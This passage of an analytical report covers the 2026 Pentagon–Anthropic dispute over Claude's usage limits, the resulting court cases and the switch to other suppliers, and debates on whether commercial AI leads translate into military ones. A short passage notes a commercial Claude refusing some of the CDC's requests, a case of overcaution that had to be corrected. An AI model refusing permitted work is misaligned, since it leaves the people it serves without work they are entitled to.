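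Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. He might instead compel it to supply Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

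Amodei refused on 26 February. In a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026), he called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

The Pentagon's best argument is that military decisions should rest with a president, whom voters can remove, rather than a chief executive, whom they can't. On this view, a commander shouldn't have to work out during an operation whether a software licence permits it. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It said it had set its limits because it knew how its models fail, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

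"Lawful" also offers less protection than it seems to, because some of the rules on autonomous weapons are the Pentagon's own policy. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reports that in June, Trump told Hegseth to submit a new version of the main directive within 90 days. On the other hand, "veto" exaggerates Anthropic's power. Its limits existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

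### Two laws and two courts

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A few hours later, American forces used Claude in an attack on Iran, according to TechBriefly (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

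The formal designation came in early March and rested on two laws. One, passed in 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, leaving the department with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that the company wanted a role in approving operations, had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

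Much of this looked weaker after the district court examined the evidence. Anthropic delivers a fixed model and can't change it or shut it down afterwards. The "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting where, by Michael's account, Anthropic said the Pentagon could call to request an exception to one of the limits. The complaint about an operation concerned a remark by an unnamed executive to a software supplier, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the department couldn't trust Anthropic, which might secretly build its own moral views into a model before delivering it.

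On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. The evidence included an email to Amodei, sent the day after the formal determination with new contract language attached, in which Michael wrote "I think we are very close here". Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

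The Pentagon did better under the 2018 law, in the federal appeals court for Washington, D.C. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk.

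At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That is true of every large language model the Pentagon buys, so the reason for singling out Anthropic is still trust. Judges are usually reluctant to overrule a defence secretary on which companies to trust.

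Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. As far as is publicly known, the designation under the 2018 law was therefore still in force at the start of December.

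### How long it took to replace Claude

Lin's rulings didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, so the removal continued during the lawsuits. The table shows the timeline. The dates up to July come mainly from memos obtained for Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth allows six months, until 27 August |
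| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer allows 180 days, until 2 September |
| 2 April | A nearly identical memo restarts the 180 days, which now end on 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells contractors to finish by 1 September |
| Mid-August | Air Force contractors learn that they don't have to remove Anthropic's products immediately |
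| 10 September | Michael says about 90 percent of classified work has moved to other models |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

The Air Force's July order went to several of the largest defence contractors and covered software in weapons and control systems. Contractors that didn't comply risked losing Pentagon business. The Air Force reversed the order a month later, but could reinstate it depending on the lawsuits.

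Contractors had trouble finding out where they used Claude, because software companies build on one another's products, so a customer may not know which model an application relies on. They also heard different accounts of what the ban covered. The Justice Department told Lin's court that the 2010 law would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military system (Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*). But in April the drone maker General Atomics told its suppliers that the restriction applied to all defence contracts (General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026)).

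The Pentagon signed new suppliers much faster than it switched to them. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks on 28 February, the day after the ban, and seven more companies had signed by 3 May, according to Live in the Future. But the Pentagon was still testing replacements in June (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Michael gave his 90 percent figure to reporters, including Vincent, who covered it in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He said that all the work on Maven, where analysts had used Claude through Palantir's software, had moved "months ago". Less than a month later, the BBC report, carried in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), indicated that the rest had moved too.

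Seven months is fast for the Pentagon, and it supports part of the transfer claim, that one general model can take over much of another's work without years of new development. It probably helped that analysts used the model through Palantir's software, so engineers could change the model without rebuilding everything around it. Vision software fitted to one drone's camera and chip would be harder to replace.

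### What the change cost and whether the substitutes were as good

There doesn't seem to be a public figure for what the switch cost the Pentagon. The total would include new security reviews, engineers' time and whatever contractors charged for rebuilding their products. Trade associations arguing against the ban told the district court that it had led to terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and "a compliance crisis", but they gave no total.

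Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the change had "been great". He said people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He didn't describe any test, and he had led the campaign against Anthropic. The comparison would also be uneven if analysts were judging the latest ChatGPT against an old version of Claude. A useful test would give the same analysts the same intelligence problems with each model and count the errors.

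Another official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, such as the lack of a connection to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

The clearest sign that some models are hard to replace comes from the National Security Agency, which kept testing Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software, on American military networks and those of countries including China and Russia. Its officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in military systems would be much harder without Mythos. A former senior official compared giving it up to "unilateral disarmament", according to *US AI arms race*. Several models may be good enough for summarising intelligence, but a hacker using the second-best model may miss a critical flaw.

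### Ways to depend less on one company

How much power a supplier keeps depends on how it delivers its product. SpaceX runs the Starlink network itself, so in 2022 it could refuse Ukraine's request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Anthropic couldn't cut off a copy of Claude on a Pentagon network, but it could decline to supply the next version. Models improve so quickly that a military left with the old version would soon fall behind.

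The Pentagon's preferred remedy is to use several suppliers. Michael told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, since any company can fall behind. But each model needs its own security approval and testing, and instructions that work with one may work badly with another. A backup supplier is useful only if staff have already tried its model on real tasks. Even then, several suppliers could object to the same use.

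Running open-weight models on government servers would give the military the most control, because nobody can withdraw a file it already has. But the government would need its own engineers and computing power, and open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and the Pentagon could hardly rule out hidden flaws in them. American developers could also stop releasing theirs.

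In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. Claude Gov, a version tuned for military use, was meant to avoid such refusals. But a custom version ties the buyer more closely to the company that made it, since engineers may have to repeat the tuning and testing for each new model.

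Legal compulsion is the most forceful option. The Defense Production Act works well for moving the government to the front of the queue for products a company already sells. It is much less clear that a president could use it to make a company sell on terms it has rejected or train a different model. A court fight could outlast the model's usefulness, and reluctant engineers may not do their best work. Companies that expected compulsion might also avoid defence work.

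In his June memorandum, Trump chose a milder form of pressure. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, with limited waivers such as the one that reportedly covers Mythos. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, told Breaking Defense that the underlying problem was "dependency on single suppliers", and that officials would still have to write the policy into each contract. Ending contracts helps only if another company will accept the terms and has a good enough model.

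### What dependence on the government does to companies

A government can put far more pressure on an AI company than it could by withdrawing its own spending alone. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because defence contractors and other government suppliers would drop it too. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

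This pressure has affected the companies' rules. Anthropic abandoned most of its restrictions before the dispute became public. OpenAI also faced pressure to add limits. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said within days that its February deal had been rushed, and OpenAI amended it to prohibit domestic surveillance of Americans, though the wording left a lot open. The Pentagon thus accepted some limits in its contract with OpenAI while punishing Anthropic, which had insisted on them. It may have thought that OpenAI's wording was weaker or that OpenAI was easier to work with.

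It is harder to show that defence work changes the models themselves. Claude Gov is one example, because its monitoring can't block requests and Anthropic can't see the risk scores that the monitoring records. But AI companies still get most of their income from businesses and consumers, and there is little public evidence that military demand has changed how they train their main models.

Employees can push back, as they did at Google. In Anthropic's case, 38 people from major AI companies warned the court that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. But staff might now find it much harder to persuade a company to refuse military work, because a single agreement can be worth more than twenty times as much as Google's Maven contract and a company that refuses may lose other customers.

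## Does a lead in commercial AI give a military lead?

If one country's armed forces can easily turn commercial AI to military use, its rivals' forces probably can too. In 2024 researchers linked to China's military described ChatBIT, a chatbot for intelligence work that they had built on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company couldn't stop anyone who had already downloaded the model from using it that way. This complicates the argument that the United States should win the commercial contest in order to be stronger in war.

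### How a lead leaks away

Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader in AI often helps its competitors advance, because knowledge about AI is hard to contain. Companies publish some of it. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Companies also release models such as Llama, which DeepSeek used in part to build the smaller versions of R1.

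Competitors can also learn from a closed model by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, which suggests that it was trained on ChatGPT's output. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer might also produce.

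Spies could also steal the best models, which sit in private data centres. Arbel and Tokson think these are easier targets than the government facilities that hold nuclear secrets. They conclude that the faster either America or China develops advanced AI, the sooner the other will have something comparable.

Arbel and Tokson also give the best examples against their own argument. Leads in stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, and so has the lead of the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. They explain that these leads depend on factories, enormous investment and skills that people learn on the job, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, paid access to models and researchers who change employers.

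AI models are easy to copy, but a weapon also depends on combat data and engineering experience, which a rival can't distil from a chatbot's answers. Even the models depend partly on industry, since developers train the best ones on huge numbers of chips from factories that use ASML's machines. A country could therefore lose its lead in models within months and still have the better weapons.

### How long followers take to catch up

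The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts, because any army can download the open-weight ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap with an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

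The gap had been only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. So if Washington stopped American companies from releasing weights, foreign armies would lose very little that they couldn't already get from Chinese companies.

The gap seems to be wider in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven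 months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2, one of the models AISI tested, "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

All these estimates depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores may make followers look closer than they are. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

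An attacker can do a lot of damage with a model that is six months behind the best. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. A defender with a better model might still find the flaws first.

### When the follower fields first

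Suppose State A's companies are three months ahead of State B's. A's armed forces take 18 months to buy, approve, test and field a system that uses a new model, and B's take 12. A starts at month 0 and fields its system at month 18. B gets a comparable model at month 3 and fields its system at month 15, three months before A.

A's commercial lead gives it a military lead only if the lead is longer than the extra time its armed forces need to field the technology. In this example, they need six months more than B's, so a three-month lead isn't enough. Epoch AI found a gap of about six and a half months in hacking. With a lead of that length, A would field the technology first, but only by about two weeks.

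Slow adoption sets an army back even further if it can't start work on a new model until it has fielded the last one. A's forces would then always be using a model between 18 and 36 months old. B's forces would be using models equivalent to those A's companies had finished 15 to 27 months earlier. On average, B's forces would be six months ahead, even though B's companies never caught up with A's.

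If both armies could field a new model in a month, A would keep its whole three-month lead. This is the best strategic argument for the Pentagon's 30-day target, since America's commercial lead helps its armed forces more if they can adopt models quickly. But ChatGPT took 203 days to reach GenAI.mil, even just for office work.

The example leaves out how long China's military takes to field such systems, which nobody outside China seems to know. A model that is three months newer may be no better at the job. A country also has to be able to use its own companies' models. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 removing Anthropic's Claude, though the company had the highest-scoring model in Raschka's comparison.

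### Spread through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told a Senate committee that a country's growth depends more on how widely it adopts new technologies than on whether it invented them (*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, 2023). By one estimate he cites, rich countries owe 93 percent of their productivity growth to knowledge from abroad. He thinks that people who ask which country will make the next breakthrough are focusing on the wrong question.

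Ding supports this with a 2020 international innovation index, whose measures he sorted into two groups. On measures of invention, such as the quality of the top universities and spending by the largest research companies, China's average world rank was 13.8, close to America's 11.9. On measures of how well new technology spreads, such as links between businesses and universities, China's average rank was 47.2 and America's was 26.9. Ding calls this China's "diffusion deficit" and compares it with the Soviet Union's after the Second World War, when outsiders who looked at Soviet inventions overestimated the country's overall technology.

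Some of this evidence is now old. Ding's cloud computing figures come from 2018, when American companies used it at more than twice the Chinese rate. He also told the senators that Chinese language models trailed by years rather than months, which is no longer true. Chinese businesses may also have become faster at adopting AI. He repeated the general argument in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) and in a podcast, Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

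Ding warned the committee that his testimony was mainly about economic growth and had less bearing on military power. In earlier work, he and Allan Dafoe use the case of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies favor armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, rather than naturally leveling the military balance.

Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies, and the war cut off its imports of crucial parts.

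At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians often didn't encrypt their radio messages, so the Germans could read detailed marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 men. Britain had a much stronger electrical industry than Russia. By 1914, half the British battle fleet aimed its guns electrically from a central position, and Britain later broke German naval codes.

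Russia was poorer than Britain in general, which could explain the difference without any special role for the electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, and found that Russia kept much closer to Britain. This makes their explanation more convincing, though they accept that one historical case can't establish a general rule.

If AI follows the same pattern, a country benefits less from having the best model than from having many engineers who can adapt good models to particular tasks. America's large AI industry should then help its armed forces even if rivals copy its models within months. But China is in a much stronger position than Russia was in 1914, because it has a large AI industry of its own and makes most of the world's small commercial drones.

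### Could a small lead become decisive?

The main reply to Ding, and to Arbel and Tokson, is that a quick follower may not have time to catch up, because AI may soon do most of the work of improving AI. A country that reached that point slightly earlier could then widen its lead, and might gain the decisive advantage that worries Aschenbrenner.

When AI progress speeds up, a country can stay the same number of months behind and still face a much larger gap in capability. Suppose that AI becomes twice as capable every year in both countries, with one country three months behind. The leader's systems are then about 19 percent more capable. If AI starts doubling in capability every month and the lag is still three months, the leader's systems are eight times as capable.

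Arbel and Tokson accept that exponential self-improvement could produce a lasting lead, but they doubt that it will happen. Developers have usually needed several times more computing power for each further step in performance, and the final limits may be chips, factories and electricity. China could do well on electricity. In 2024 it added generating capacity equal to about a third of the entire American grid's, which was many times what the United States added. Arbel and Tokson overstate this when they say that China added more than the entire American grid has.

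They may be right about diminishing returns, but past trends are weak evidence here, since people did most of the research that produced them. Even if AI improves quickly, a military would have to use an eightfold advantage within three months, before the follower gets the same systems. It might manage that in a cyberattack, which needs no new factories. But even a brilliant drone design would have to be tested and produced, which could take too long unless the same AI had made those steps much faster.

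### China's military-civil fusion

China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to get civilian technology into the armed forces. It serves the government's aim of modernising the People's Liberation Army (PLA) by 2035 and having "world-class" forces by 2049, according to Daily Excelsior's *China’s deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US*. If the policy worked as intended, Chinese companies and universities would cooperate willingly with the PLA, whereas the Pentagon has to negotiate for such cooperation.

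In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown's CSET studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Established defence companies and institutes still led, but CSET says that newer vendors and research institutions also appear to play "a consequential role".

Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* reports that 1,560 organisations in the study won at least one award. Vendors from outside the traditional defence sector won 764 contracts, roughly a quarter of the total. Among 338 repeat winners that the researchers examined more closely, nearly three-quarters were nontraditional vendors that reported no state ownership. Many private companies therefore sell AI to the Chinese military, but the established suppliers seem to win more contracts each.

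This fits with the earlier CSET study of contracts from 2020, which found that most of the PLA's suppliers of AI equipment were private companies founded after 2010. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a story reprinted by Magzter, said the newer data indicated that the PLA had drawn on universities and private companies more systematically than the American military had. Chinese contracts alone can't establish that, because the comparison also requires a similar count of the Pentagon's suppliers and some way of telling which purchases worked.

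The PLA's public requests for proposals show what it hopes to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of them from the same two years. They covered every domain of war and included tools to help commanders make decisions and software to combine data from many sensors. CSET also describes the PLA as embracing prototypes and short deadlines, and presents this as a reason for the United States to reform its own purchasing. If the PLA meets those deadlines, which the requests alone can't establish, China could be in the position of State B.

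### DeepSeek in the Chinese military

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a leading Chinese commercial model entering military use. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) cites procurement documents that show the PLA adopting it. PLA experts want to build DeepSeek into the whole chain from surveillance and intelligence to command, rather than treat it as a single product. The Jamestown Foundation, the Washington research institute that published the article, reports that several defence companies have won contracts related to DeepSeek.

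Because DeepSeek releases its weights, the PLA has avoided the kind of dispute that the Pentagon had with Anthropic. But the contracts aren't evidence of how well the systems work, and some suppliers may be unreliable. One private company had won some of the largest DeepSeek contracts, and the PLA has banned it from procurement for a year for submitting false bidding documents.

Chinese experts describe serious obstacles to military use of AI. For a 2024 CSET report, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles about AI and war. Their writers worried about poor military data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the systems. Similar problems slow the Pentagon, and China has the added difficulty of not having fought a major war since 1979. Experts who want larger budgets have a reason to dwell on weaknesses, but the articles still make it harder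 to believe that military-civil fusion has removed the steps between a good model and a useful weapon.

CSET's study of the 2020 contracts raised the possibility that the PLA could respond to weak networks by putting AI directly on its weapons, so that they could work partly or entirely by themselves. Small, efficient models would then be more important to China than the largest ones.

### The case for chip export controls

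American limits on selling advanced chips to China rest on the claim that commercial AI transfers readily to military use. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department announced its first broad controls. It said China was using advanced computing to produce military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics.

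The controls cover civilian buyers because chips a Chinese company buys could help the PLA, either directly or through the models the company trains on them. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a comment to the department from the Washington think tank FDD, says the rivalry will increasingly depend on how well each country turns innovation into military and economic supremacy.

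According to ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, the first version of the rules limited a chip's computing performance and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. After Nvidia designed the weaker H800 for China, later versions focused on computing performance. The controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips, especially ASML's, and restrict the help Americans can give to advanced chip factories in China.

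Washington has tightened and loosened the chip rules several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The first broad controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| October 2023 | New limits cover the H800 |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Framework, which would limit chip sales to most of the world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for the H20, another weaker chip for China, but agrees that summer to grant them |
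| May 2025 | It drops the Diffusion Framework just before companies have to comply |
| January 2026 | It begins to consider sales of the much stronger H200 to China case by case |
| November 2026 | It tightens restrictions again in the week that Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

In early December 2026 China therefore still faced controls on chips and chip-making machines, and the limits on chips were tighter than a month earlier. Throughout these changes, the department has barred sales of advanced chips to the Chinese military. The disagreement is about how much to sell to everyone else. According to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a package of bills to strengthen the controls in April 2026, a few of the dozens that members of Congress had proposed.

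### Have the controls weakened the Chinese military?

CSET's procurement research provides the best public evidence that advanced chips matter to the PLA. The PLA has sought advanced American-designed chips, and it uses language models that Chinese companies trained on such chips. CSET infers that looser export controls would help the PLA develop AI for command, surveillance and targeting. This is reasonable, and the PLA's use of DeepSeek suggests that selling chips to civilian companies can indirectly help an army. But the evidence doesn't show how much the existing controls have held the PLA back.

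The PLA may be finding substitutes for American chips. In 2025 a Jamestown researcher told Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, that the PLA was turning to Chinese-made hardware. Reuters couldn't confirm this, but its review of procurement notices and patents found that PLA affiliates wanted and used chips from China's Huawei. They may have chosen Huawei because American chips were hard to get, or because Beijing was pressing Chinese organisations to buy local products.

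An army also needs far fewer chips to run a model than a company needs to train one. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory if each parameter occupies one byte. Two servers with eight H200s each could hold it with memory left over, so 1,600 chips could run a hundred copies. American prosecutors have described smuggling operations larger than that. Export controls are therefore unlikely to stop the PLA from using a good chatbot in its headquarters, though they could limit its ability to run large teams of AI agents around the clock. They matter even less for drones, which need only cheap chips.

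The controls could do more by slowing the Chinese companies that train new models. In 2023 Ding reported that he and a colleague had found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and three trained on Chinese ones. If controls widened the gap between State A and State B from three months to nine, B would field its system at month 21 instead of month 15, and A would be first by three months. But four years after the controls began, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind. This small gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, because without them it might have been even smaller, or Chinese companies might have taken the lead.

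Critics think the policy does too much harm for such uncertain gains. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* complains that the policy dragged Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment for chip factories, into a contest between the United States and China. CSET's researchers support controls but see limits to what they can achieve. Bresnick said the wide range of technologies that the PLA is buying "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization", as quoted in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

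An exception in world trade rules lets governments restrict trade to protect essential security interests, for example in goods that supply a military. Liu and Lee (2026) argue in *Strategic Stalemates* that this exception doesn't cover commercial or dual-use chips and AI models. If it covered goods bought almost entirely by civilians, it could cover almost any useful technology. The United States has long maintained that each country judges its own security interests, so the argument is unlikely to change American policy.

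Procurement records could be a better test of how the controls affect the PLA. If the controls are hurting it, some of its tenders should fail because no bidder can supply the chips, or its projects should fall behind after the rules tighten and speed up after they loosen. If the PLA buys Huawei chips and keeps to its schedule, the controls may still be slowing China's AI companies, but they aren't doing much to stop the PLA from using the models those companies have already made.
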